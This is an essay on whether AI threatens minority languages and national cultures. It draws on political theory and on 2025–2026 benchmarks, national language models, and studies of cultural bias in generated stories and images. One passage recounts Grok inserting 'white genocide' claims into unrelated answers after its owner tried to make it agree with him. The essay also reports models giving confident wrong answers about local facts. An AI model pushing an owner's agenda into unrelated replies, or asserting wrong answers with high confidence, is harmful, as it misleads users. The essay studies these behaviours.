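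Suppose a trader in Ibadan, Nigeria, asks a chatbot in Yoruba about import duties and gets a muddled answer. She asks again in English and gets a good one, so next time she starts in English. If enough people do the same, Yoruba loses one of its uses without anyone having chosen that, as with the Danish shopkeepers. Less new Yoruba text then appears online, so developers have less to train the next model on.

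Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, conclude that AI will probably speed up language loss on a large scale. They compared how strong 7,613 languages are offline with how much each appears in web pages, Wikipedia and AI datasets. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence online, while Javanese has more than 69 million and very little. About 27% of languages were strong in daily life and nearly absent online. But the data cover a single period, so they cannot show that any language has declined because it was missing from the web. This group is also broader than the phrase "spoken by millions" suggests, because Khanna and Li count any language above the median as strong offline, and most languages have far fewer than a million speakers.

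Writing aids could also weaken a language by reducing its range, even if it keeps all its speakers, because people who accept the same suggestions write more alike.

AI can also remove reasons to switch to a larger language. Translation lets a trader read a customs manual that exists only in English. Speech tools help people who speak a language but never learned to read it, which is common where schools teach in another one. An AI tutor that spoke good Breton could practise every evening with adults whose parents never passed the language on. Whether AI does more harm or good therefore depends heavily on how well it handles smaller languages.

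### How large the gap is now

In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on the same 11,829 exam-style questions in each of 29 languages. An AI model translated the questions, other models checked the translations, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages. The highest score in English was 80.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a model developed in China, had the highest score in Yoruba, 57.0%, which was 22.5 points below its own English score of 79.5%.

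Two tests from 2026 cover newer models. For *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), professionals translated five kinds of task into 12 Southeast Asian languages, eight of which have little text for training. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The agents had to use the email, calendar and other apps on a simulated phone, in English and ten other major languages. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores below can be compared within each row but not between tests.

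| Test | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues, exam questions | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 57.0% (Yoruba) |
| Han and colleagues, school mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 96.4% (eight low-resource languages) |
| Han and colleagues, school mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 93.2% | 36.2% (the same eight) |
| Caciolai and colleagues, tasks on a phone | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% (ten major languages) |
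| Caciolai and colleagues, tasks on a phone | Qwen3.6-35B, an open model | 56.6% | 38.2% (the same ten) |

A Khmer speaker with access to a leading commercial model now has little reason to switch to English for school mathematics, but one who depends on a small model that runs on a cheap computer has a strong reason to. The Javanese results also count against Khanna and Li's prediction. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics in all 12 languages, including Javanese, so the language's small presence on the web has not kept a good model from working in it.

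The gap is harder to close when an agent has to act. Caciolai and colleagues tested seven agents, and all of them did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. In the one model family where they varied size, larger models did not narrow the gap, because English scores rose faster than the rest. These agents were already a generation behind the best ones by December 2026, so today's figures may be better.

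Translation shows the widest differences between small languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 out of 1 on hard passages in Maltese but 0.63 in Quechua and 0.62 in Fijian, although Maltese has roughly half a million speakers and Quechua has several million. The most likely explanation is that Maltese is an official language of the European Union, whose translators have been producing Maltese text for two decades. If so, the quality of a people's AI depends partly on what governments did for its language long before AI existed, and Quechua speakers have more reason to complain about those governments than about Anthropic. The gap is closing, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.50 in Quechua, and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 0.64.

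On the available evidence, Yoruba still lags behind English and Korean. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports five earlier Claude models' scores on a professionally translated exam. The models scored 52.7% to 80.3% as high in Yoruba as in English, and at least 93% as high in Korean.

Some of the measured gap comes from the tests themselves. One task for the phone agents asked for events whose "titles" began with a certain word, and the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles. Caciolai and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed about 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation of the tasks and 10% to the automatic grader. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French, sometimes more than models lost in Swahili, which is implausible because French has so much text. It attributes such results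 partly to translation errors and details of the evaluation.

These tests measure models rather than speakers, so they provide no evidence about the long-run loss of a language. To find out whether AI that works badly in Yoruba leads people to stop using the language, researchers would have to follow Yoruba speakers for years and record which language they use for each purpose, including talking to their children. They would then have to compare them with speakers of a similar language that AI handles well. Until someone does this, the story of the trader is only a plausible mechanism.

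### Suggestions that change how people write

There is better evidence that writing aids change how people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write short English texts on subjects such as a favourite food, a festival, and a request to a boss for leave. About half of each group wrote without AI, and the rest received autocomplete suggestions from an AI model as they typed.

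With the suggestions, the two groups' writing became more alike, mostly because the Indians moved towards American styles. The Indians kept about 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%, but the Indians had to correct more of what they kept, and the Americans' writing sped up more. The suggestions also favoured American subjects, such as Christmas when the topic was a festival, though this is more a problem of cultural content than of language.

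Because the researchers compared people with and without the tool, the suggestions very likely caused the shift. But the participants wrote in English, in one session, with a model from 2024. The experiment cannot show whether they would still write like Americans after they stopped using the tool, or how a similar tool would affect writing in Hindi or Tamil. A user can also ask a current model to keep an Indian style, an option the autocomplete did not offer.

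Even a lasting change of this kind would matter little to Kymlicka. Indians who write blander emails have the same options as before, so the change affects the culture's character but not its structure. It matters more to Margalit and Raz. When a tool in a school or government office keeps offering to replace Indian phrases with American ones, it treats the Indian phrases as mistakes. But the disrespect is mild because people can ignore the suggestions, and a setting for Indian English would remove most of it.

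### If translation becomes good enough

Suppose the gap closes and everyone has an earpiece that translates speech well and instantly. A woman who speaks only Breton could then see a doctor in Paris, follow a university lecture or negotiate a lease. She would no longer have to choose between assimilating and doing without them. The own-culture objection, that another culture could supply her options, also becomes less threatening, because she can use French options without giving up Breton.

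This helps her, but it may weaken her claim to Breton schools and offices. The state could say it has given her an interpreter and owes her nothing more. Political theorists have only begun to work on this. The abstract for *Linguistic Justice and Technology*, a panel at the European Consortium for Political Research, describes the questions as "so far largely unexplored".

The state's answer leaves out cost. Machine translation weakens the need for public services in a minority language, but it also makes them much cheaper to provide. A town that could not afford a Breton version of every form can now produce one for almost nothing and pay a Breton speaker to check it. This removes the usual reason, and the best excuse, for denying a small minority public services in its own language.

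It also matters who does the translating. In *Linguistic Justice*, the Belgian political philosopher Philippe Van Parijs distinguishes three meanings of linguistic justice: fair cooperation, equality of opportunities and parity of esteem. Cooperation is unfair when one side does all the work of learning the other's language. Opportunities are unequal when native speakers of the common language get the better jobs. A good translation earpiece would largely solve both problems. Parity of esteem concerns the standing of the languages and their speakers. In his 2011 book on the subject, Van Parijs compared a rule that one group always adapts to the other's language with a rule that one caste always bows when it meets another.

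Cardiff University's *An Existentialist Challenge to the Babel Fish* (2025) argues that universal translation could also end the bowing, because nobody has to adapt if everyone wears an earpiece and speaks the language they prefer. That seems right for two people who meet in the street, but it is less clear for a government office. If the tax authority writes only in French and leaves Breton speakers to run its letters through an app, they still have to adapt, though with little effort. Nobody has to adapt if the authority instead writes to each citizen in their own language and accepts replies in it. Both arrangements use the same software and give people the same options, so only an argument from esteem can explain why the second is better.

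Translation may also undermine the remedy Van Parijs favoured. He defended the spread of English as a common language. He also wanted each language community to have a territory where newcomers must learn the local language, so that everybody would be at home somewhere. But a French speaker with a translation earpiece could live in Ghent for years without learning Dutch. Flemish people might find that as disrespectful as having to speak French to him. Van Parijs also warns that inequality between languages isn't always an injustice, and that some linguistic injustice may be worth accepting for the sake of justice overall.

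The Cardiff essay also raises a worry about people's relationship to their own words. When someone speaks through a translator, her listener gets the content but never hears the words she chose. On De Schutter's argument from existing projects, this matters more in some lives than in others. The Welsh comic poet could not continue her work through a translator, because her jokes depend on the Welsh, while the Welsh dentist could continue hers and would lose mainly the small talk.

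It is hard to guess how good translation would affect a language over generations. Breton parents would have less reason to raise their children in French, because French would no longer be the only way to a career. But their grandchildren would have less reason to learn Breton, because they could understand their grandmother without it. The Cardiff essay predicts that fewer people will learn a second language, which would be bad for languages that survive mainly among bilinguals.

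A people that relied on translation for its public life would also rely on whoever supplied it. Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI makes a model for Cantonese, told Fortune that nobody wants to depend on a supplier "who can turn it off" (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). If a Breton speaker needs a translation earpiece to use a hospital, the hospital needs either a second supplier or a contract that guarantees the service, but Brittany does not necessarily need to build its own translation system.

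### Four national models

Several governments have decided to build their own AI anyway, for reasons of language, industry and security. Four of these projects stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Model | Who decided what went into it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amália (Portugal) | University researchers, with public money | Launched 1 July 2026 |
| BİLGE (Turkey) | A state research centre | Release planned for 11 December 2026 |
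| Chariot-1 (India) | A company that the government selected | Launched 26 November 2026 |
| Syayvo (Ukraine) | A telecoms company, a ministry and an expert committee | Late; public access planned for January 2027 |

Amália is a language model built to counter the dominance of Brazilian Portuguese. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so models tend to write "trem" for a train where people in Portugal write "comboio". *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Portuguese universities started from EuroLLM, an open European model, and trained it further on 5.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the national web archive, after removing all Brazilian web addresses. A linguist wrote 200 examples on idiom, spelling and similar matters. Amália did about as well as other open models of its size on most translated tests, and better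 on tests written for European Portuguese.

Portugal's government launched Amália, an open language model, in the name of "digital sovereignty", with €5.5 million from the country's recovery plan and another €1.5 million for a second phase, according to Amado (2026), in *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"*. The prime minister's reason was Europe's dependence on foreign and especially American technology, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Yet the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 to write many of the training answers, because they judged it the best open model for European Portuguese. In September the government promised a version for public services that handles voice and images, according to RTP's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento* (2026).

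Portuguese is secure in Portugal, so Kymlicka's argument gives Amália little support. Margalit and Raz's argument gives it more, because when a Portuguese ministry answers citizens in Brazilian Portuguese, it suggests that their own variety is not worth getting right. That is a good reason to fix the ministry's chatbot, and €7 million is not much to pay for it.

The state research centre TÜBİTAK BİLGEM built BİLGE. Anadolu Ajansı's *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak* says the centre gathered about a trillion words of Turkish from books, newspapers, official documents and the web, and trained two of BİLGE's five models from scratch. People will download the models and run them on their own machines, so the centre will not see what they type, which is a sensible safeguard when a state supplies its citizens with a chatbot. The agency says the model puts Turkey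 at the centre in place of a "default culture" and uses Turkish as its primary language of thought. In one example, BİLGE translated "rice pudding" as "sütlaç", the Turkish dish, while rival models translated it literally.

Han and colleagues found that models reason better in English than in the user's language, so the claim about thinking in Turkish has some basis. But the language a model reasons in matters to a Turkish user only if it changes the answers. The larger problem is for Turkey's Kurdish speakers. A state model for Turkish adds to the advantage Turkish already has over Kurdish, which is the kind of imbalance Kymlicka thinks minority rights should correct.

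India's government instead chose companies to build models for it. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) says that Chariot Artificial Intelligence was among the first four teams selected. Its main innovation is meant to reduce the cost of using AI in Indian languages. Companies usually charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes, and a standard system may split a sentence in an Indian script into far more tokens than its English equivalent. Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, which it says uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's method. A Tamil speaker who pays more than an English speaker for the same answer is in the position of Kymlicka's Aboriginal bidders, and Chariot's method is a good way to help her without restricting anyone. Chariot's speech model covers English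 and ten Indian languages, but India's constitution lists 22, so someone still has to decide whether to add the others.

Ukraine has involved the most people in its language model, Syayvo, and is the furthest behind. Under a June 2025 agreement, the telecoms company Kyivstar develops and pays for the model, while the digital ministry coordinates experts, prepares data and sets the ethical framework (Pylypiv, *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*, 2026). Citizens chose the name in a poll on a government app. The team missed launch dates in December 2025 and spring 2026, partly because it decided to train a small model first to work out its methods. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that Syayvo builds on Google's Gemma 3 and draws on material from about 90 institutions. It also reports that the model is reviewed by a committee of more than 70 experts in language, culture and history,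 ethics and law, and science. In November the project was still asking volunteers to correct scanned archive pages.

Ukraine also took a cheaper step in August, when the ministry's AI centre and outside researchers published a ranking of how well models handle Ukrainian, partly to catch Russian-influenced phrasing that machine-translated tests had hidden. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) lists the early leaders as a Google model, a series that the institute INSAIT built on another Google model, and Lapa, from a community of Ukrainian developers. Ukrainians have a historical grievance about Russian pressure on their language, and Portugal has no comparable one. Kymlicka now gives such grievances considerable weight. But this grievance is against Russia, and a Google model was already among the best at Ukrainian in this ranking.

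These projects also weaken Abiri and Towfigh's point about cost. Amália was cheap because it built on someone else's work, and Ting says Votee trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Such models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, but a region with a modest budget can afford one that fills in forms and answers the phone.

### What speakers of a language can ask for

Any of the theories would support consultation. Quechua speakers who report bad translations are asking little of a developer, and a public ranking like Ukraine's gives the developer a reason to listen. Anthropic already publishes scores by language for its current Claude models, and a government could reasonably ask every large developer to do the same.

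The case for local adaptation is strongest where poor performance limits speakers' options, so Kymlicka's argument supports adaptation for Quechua and Fijian much more than for Portuguese. The argument from esteem can also support adaptation for Portugal. In both cases, a well-adapted foreign model would be enough. Communities that supply recordings or texts can set terms for their use, as Māori organisations do.

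Public funding has the broadest support. Miller's point about coordination applies almost exactly, because each user picks the tool that works best today and nobody has a reason to pay for digitising the archive. Kymlicka's concern with fairness implies that the money should go first to the languages that both the market and the state have neglected, such as Kurdish in Turkey or Mirandese, which a few thousand people speak in north-eastern Portugal. Most national models instead start with the majority language.

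Conditions on deployment make good sense for public services. Tamir, Patten and Van Parijs all give reasons why a tax office that buys an AI system should require it to work about equally well in each official language, and test it before use. The same condition is harder to justify for private products. If Fiji required every chatbot on sale there to speak good Fijian, some companies would probably leave, and Fijians would lose tools they now use in English.

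No argument from language supports a veto. Keeping an English-speaking chatbot out of Nigeria would not improve anyone's Yoruba, and the trader in Ibadan would still get the muddled answer.

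## AI that carries a people's public culture

A chatbot can write perfect Finnish and still make mistakes about Finland, such as muddling the civil war of 1918 or suggesting an inappropriate toast for a funeral. People now ask AI systems about their own history, festivals and monuments, so these systems help to form a people's picture of itself, as schools, museums and television already do. Miller wants citizens to argue about that picture on equal terms, and Tamir wants them to recognise themselves in it. Both have reason to care if much of it comes from a foreign company that has given little thought to those citizens.

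### A foreign default inside the school

Abiri and Towfigh come closest to extending Kymlicka's theory to this problem. They argue that a model takes its cultural default from mostly Western text. Training turns that text into billions of numbers, called parameters, so nobody can trace an answer back to particular texts or remove one culture's influence. They think this makes the default irreversible, and that later alignment changes the model's answers but not the default.

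A minority's texts may well be in the training data. The complaint is that the minority's ideas then count as departures from a norm it had no part in setting, so the technology "subordinates by inclusion".

Abiri and Towfigh think existing cultural rights cannot deal with the cultural slant of AI models. Those rights mostly give a group some space of its own, such as a bilingual school or an exemption for religious dress. A group can choose the books in its own school, but it cannot keep the useful parts of a model and leave out the slant, which runs through the whole product. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum gets secular Western reasoning along with it, and a minority-language classroom gets a model in which its language is marginal.

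If they are right, Kymlicka's external protections have a gap, because here the group's own teachers bring the outside culture in.

The evidence for this is thin. For the example of the religious school, Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2022 article about how online platforms rank and moderate religious posts, which is a different problem. They cite no study of what pupils learn from an AI-assisted curriculum. A teacher in a Catholic school can also ask an AI for a Catholic account of marriage and reject the answer if it is poor.

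Their contrast with books is also too sharp. A history textbook translated from English has a slant on every page, and removing a chapter would not make it Welsh. A better reason to worry about chatbots is that each pupil gets a different answer and possibly no adult in the school ever sees it, whereas a teacher can read a textbook before the class does.

### Can anybody change the default?

"Irreversible" covers two claims. Nobody can trace most of a model's answers to particular texts, but that does not mean that further training cannot change the answers or what lies behind them.

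Abiri and Towfigh themselves end by recommending methods that do this. One lets a large model draw on small models, each trained on a community's own texts. Another redesigns alignment so that a model represents the whole range of human values and not just the majority's. They say that alignment can change only the surface, but if that were true, the second method would be no use to them.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, provide some evidence about what further training does. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions needed local knowledge and others did not. After adjusting for difficulty, they calculated:

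*knowledge gap = (local-language score − English score, on local questions) − (local-language score − English score, on general questions)*

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of how much easier local knowledge is to retrieve in the local language. The result was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language tested. A model that has the relevant knowledge about Greece may still answer questions about it worse in Greek than in English because its Greek is weak. This may also explain why *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) got better accounts of everyday customs in English, even for countries such as Indonesia, since its raw results mix knowledge with fluency.

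Five of the models had each received further training in one language. Bielik, a Polish model, scored 0.75 higher in Polish than in English on local questions and 0.41 lower on general ones, so its knowledge gap was 0.75 + 0.41 = 1.16, which is 0.40 above the average for general models in Polish. Two Greek models also beat the average for their language, by 0.32 and 0.44. A Persian and an Arabic model fell 0.16 below the averages for theirs, although both had become more fluent. Zhang and colleagues infer that the training added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly fluency in Persian and Arabic. Five models are too few to settle this. The measure also compares two languages, so a rise does not prove that the model gained new facts.

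In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2025) gives a reason to think a model's defaults are hard to change. Elon Musk wanted Grok, his company's chatbot, to agree with him more. His engineers resorted to adding standing instructions, and in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods had failed, but he assumes the engineers had tried them. Many of the disputed answers also concerned matters on which most reliable sources agree, such as the causes of climate change. It may be much easier to teach a model customs such as how Finns behave at a funeral.

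The default seems expensive to change, and only some people can change it. A university in Athens can retrain an open model, but only OpenAI can retrain the one behind ChatGPT. A people that dislikes ChatGPT's account of its history therefore needs OpenAI's cooperation or a good alternative, but it does not need a law controlling how every company trains its models.

### Is an AI company like a state?

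Kymlicka's point that a state cannot be culturally neutral seems to hold for an AI company too. If a user asks for a picture of a wedding without saying where, the system has to show some kind of wedding. *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* (2026) describes how businesses and governments shape the values of AI systems, both deliberately and unintentionally.

But Kymlicka's case against the state depends on more than the fact that it has to choose. A state also taxes its citizens, makes them obey its laws and owes them equal treatment. A Breton speaker can switch chatbots but not tax authorities, and the company behind a chatbot has never claimed to represent her. Kymlicka also aimed his charge of a double standard at bodies that try to turn people into a nation, and companies don't usually try to do that with their users.

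A company is more like a state when its users have no real alternative. Competition may not give them one because, as Zuckerman points out, the large models all learn from much the same texts. But Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MSQA*, a test of cultural knowledge, that some Chinese models did much better on questions about Chinese culture than on questions about Japan or Thailand. The choice of model therefore makes some difference, though it may not help people whose culture every developer neglects.

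When a public school adopts a chatbot, liberal nationalists do not need the comparison. The school is part of the state, so it already has a duty not to favour one group's culture without good reason, and buying a product from California does not remove that duty. Kymlicka's argument therefore applies first to the ministry that buys the chatbot, and to the company mainly through the conditions the ministry puts in the contract.

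### What current models know about cultures

A ministry that wanted to set such conditions would need to know how good the systems are. Chen and colleagues wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, each with one short answer, on subjects such as history, customs and symbols. They put each question to 21 models five times. Three results show how differently the models behave when they do not know the answer.

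| Model | Correct | No definite answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Gemini got the most right, but Claude misled users least often. Avoiding misleading answers may matter more to a school, because a pupil who gets no answer can ask someone else. Chen and colleagues measured some models' confidence, and most of these models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported being more than 90% sure. Web search raised the accuracy of two models by four or five percentage points and that of a third by almost nothing.

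GPT-5.5 did better on the French and Russian questions than on the English ones, and worst on the Chinese, so these scores do not show that models know English-speaking cultures best. The mix of easy and hard questions also differs between languages, and the writers revised or replaced many questions that other models had answered too easily. The test shows that models still make many mistakes about obscure local facts. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested, so the error rates may already be lower.

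Knowing facts is also different from knowing how people behave. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour were in 10 situations. They asked four language models to predict each society's average ratings. The predictions varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter, with an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about the first two.

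About 70% of the people surveyed were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its predictions. A more serious limitation is that at least three of the models did little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more of it might have helped them.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied whose values the models shared. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. As Zuckerman reports, they found that the models' idea of the average human leaned towards people in rich Western countries. In 2024 Tao and colleagues also compared models with national surveys, and found a poorer match for less developed or non-English-speaking countries.

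The newer models also lean toward the United States, but their default answers are closer to their predictions of what Americans would say than to what Americans actually say. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States. But when the researchers compared those answers with what people in each society had said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90.

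### How AI portrays peoples

Even a model with a good deal of information about a country may portray it as a tourist brochure would. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial image generators from OpenAI and Google. These systems use a language model to rewrite the user's request before drawing anything, and users usually cannot see this step or turn it off. The researchers sent 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", first without a country and then for 31 combinations of place and language.

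The rewritten requests changed least for the United States. The systems added pyramids, sphinxes and hieroglyphs for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico. At least one of ten typical words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten requests for Swiss and Nordic settings, whatever their subject.

Urman and colleagues then gave the original and the rewritten requests to two other image models that have no rewriting step. Pubs and cobblestones became typical of British pictures, and kangaroos of Australian ones, only with the rewritten requests. For India, some stereotypes appeared with both versions. Much of the stereotyping in this test therefore came from the rewriting step, which a company could change without retraining its image model. This counts against Abiri and Towfigh's view that the remedy must lie in training. The test is limited because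 every request for a particular place named that place, and someone who asks for "a living room in Finland" may want it to look Finnish. The researchers did not test what a Finn gets by asking in Finnish for just "a living room".

The same thing happens in stories. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five older models write children's stories for 193 nationalities on 125 topics. They trained a program to guess the nationality from the text, which it did almost perfectly for GPT-4o mini's stories. They then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality, such as names and sports. With 9% to 17% of the vocabulary removed, depending on the model, the program did no better than chance. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in the stories for all 193 nationalities.

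The stories are still not all the same. Even with those words removed, two GPT-4o mini stories on one topic for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word phrases. But Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found similar plots when they asked the same model for 50 stories from each of 236 countries. In most, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event.

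Margalit and Raz's argument from self-respect fits this evidence best, but it does not imply that every stereotype is an injury. Switzerland and Finland were among the countries that the image generators reduced most to stereotypes, yet few Swiss people feel despised because foreigners associate them with fondue. A stereotype does more harm when it repeats a contempt that people already meet elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues checked the words tied to each country against a published list of stereotypes. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the words that matched were offensive on average. But matches were rare, making up fewer than 2% of the words for any country in GPT-4o mini's stories. The case is strongest where a school or ministry uses such material.

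Liberal nationalists have another reason to dislike the small-town plot. Kymlicka and Tamir both insist that members may change their culture, and a story that always ends with a return to tradition favors a people's conservatives over its reformers. An Egyptian feminist and an Egyptian who is tired of pharaohs could both complain about the picture and want different ones in its place.

A model that scores higher on a quiz about a culture may still misrepresent it. In *Culture in the Code* (2026), the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder uses Clifford Geertz's account of Balinese cockfights, where men bet large sums on what look like losing terms. The bets make sense only as a way of showing loyalty and saving face. A model could get every rule of the cockfight right and still explain the betting as a mistake. Catching that error takes people who know the culture well. In *Do Language Models Understand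 Igbo Culture?* (2026), Igbo experts gave models' answers much lower marks for accuracy and depth than an AI judge did, so a developer that relied on the AI judge would have thought its product better than it was.

### Does AI narrow people's options?

Bad pictures of Egypt do not limit what Egyptians can do, so they leave Kymlicka's context of choice intact. To support his argument, researchers would have to find that people were giving up ways of life, or no longer learning about them, because of what AI systems offered. These studies measured what models produce and did not follow the people who read it.

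Zuckerman describes one way AI could make the dominant culture's assumptions more common: people post AI-written text online, developers train new models on it, and the assumptions spread a little further with each generation of models. Schmer-Galunder compares this to eighteenth-century German forestry, when planners replaced mixed forests with rows of timber trees. Output rose at first, but over several generations the soil became poorer and the forests began to die.

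The comparison with spruces is a useful warning about damage that takes a long time to show. But people, unlike trees, can notice what is being lost and restore it. They can teach their children a dance that no chatbot has described properly, and developers can choose what to train on. The loop is a reason to watch for a loss of options, but nobody has yet shown that one has occurred.

Miller's point about markets seems more relevant. Suppose a small publisher in Slovenia runs a website on the country's regional customs. Readers start asking a chatbot instead, though much of its information came from that website. Each reader saves a few minutes, but the site loses its advertising and the publisher closes it. Nobody then records how the customs change, though many readers would have paid a little to keep the site going.

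Chen and colleagues found English sources that directly answered only 43 of their 913 non-English questions. This suggests that if local publishers disappear, the knowledge they publish may be lost, and future models will be worse as well. The archive is the kind of shared good that Miller thinks a state may pay for.

This is an argument for paying the people who write and record, whoever builds the models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows what such people can do. Zuckerman describes how its staff explained their plans to elders and won the community's consent, then held a contest between canoe-racing teams to record spoken Māori. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 300 hours. The recordings now support a transcription system and a language-learning app, and could open up three decades of radio archives. A national chatbot would cost far more and still need such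 an archive to learn from.

### Why not let each user choose?

A simpler remedy would be to let each person pick a cultural setting, or have the system infer it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested the second idea with measurement units. They used 3,672 conversations, in versions with more or fewer hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop. After two hints, the better models could nearly always name the country when asked, but they often still gave the temperature or distance in the wrong units. Most of the problem went away when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, so this simple kind of personal adaptation is close to working.

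Liberal nationalists would say that personal settings are not enough. Such settings would not save the Slovenian website, and an Egyptian who sets her own chatbot to "modern Egypt" does not change what her neighbours see, or what a pupil in Berlin sees when looking up Cairo. If her self-respect depends partly on how others regard Egyptians, changing her own settings cannot fully protect it.

Miller would add that citizens need some common material to argue about. If an AI system tailors each pupil's history lesson to the family background it infers, children from nationalist homes and children from immigrant homes may never hear each other's version of that history. Even if both groups like their lessons, they could grow up with less to discuss with each other.

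A setting also can only draw on what the model has already learned. In Eriksson and colleagues' test, the models' predictions made societies look far too similar, even when the models were given the society's name. None of the four models' predictions showed the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the questions were in Arabic. An Algerian who chose the "Algeria" setting might therefore get answers that reflect little of Algeria's own culture.

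These are good reasons to care about the default, but not to take the settings away. A Turkish atheist or a woman with one Korean and one Kenyan parent may need answers that no national default would give. Forcing the default on them would be what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction. A shared default can also present several accounts. Abiri and Towfigh fear that one model's outlook will narrow democratic debate, and a single national outlook could do the same within one country. A school system that gave every pupil the main rival accounts of a civil war would serve Miller's purpose better than one official version or a different version for each pupil.

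### The cosmopolitan answer

Cosmopolitans would question whether there is a national culture for AI to portray accurately. Natale, Biggio and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI cultures*, want AI to reflect many cultures, but following the critic Raymond Williams, they note that cultures also belong to "social and economic groups within a nation", and they warn against treating any culture as fixed. For example, Western writers often present affection for robots as a Japanese trait, though people everywhere form such bonds. A developer that asked for the authentic Japanese default might get another stereotype, only with more official backing.

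Waldron would add that living cultures have always borrowed. A Finnish teenager who learns about Diwali from a chatbot and invents a new way to celebrate midsummer has lost nothing. If AI leads Finns to mix customs faster and they like the results, a cosmopolitan sees no harm to repair. Kymlicka mostly agrees, because he thinks a culture's members may change its character as they please.

But the measured output doesn't look much like cultural mixing. In a mixed culture, a living room in Helsinki might have a Turkish rug, a Japanese games console and no view of the snow. The image generators included the snow, and the story-writing model gave countries where people live very differently the same plot with different national details. These outputs are poor material for the life Waldron recommends, one built from fragments of many cultures.

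So a cosmopolitan can join a liberal nationalist in asking for better portrayals, an option to switch off hidden rewriting, and perhaps public money for local archives. They disagree about why Finns should have any special standing. A cosmopolitan would consult Finns because they know about Finland, and would consult foreign historians of Finland for the same reason. A liberal nationalist thinks Finns also have a claim because they are the people being portrayed and have to live with the portrayal. That claim is easiest to accept for what Finnish schools teach with AI, and much harder to accept for what a chatbot tells a reader in Brazil.

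## AI that gives everyday moral advice

Moral advice from an AI system can set what is good for a national group against what is good for its individual members. When people ask about Finnish or Finland's history, what is good for individual Finns is mostly good for Finns as a group too. People choose how to live from options that their culture supplies, which is why Kymlicka wants the culture to be secure. But someone may ask an AI for advice because she wants to reject one of those options and can't say so at home. If the group controlled the answer, it would be protecting its culture from one of its own members.

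### How many people ask

In Elon University's May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults said they used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53%, or about one American adult in seven, turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. In Britain, Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular users go to AI for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes an October 2026 poll of British adults who had consulted AI about their relationships or other personal matters. More than half rated its help above that of people close to them.

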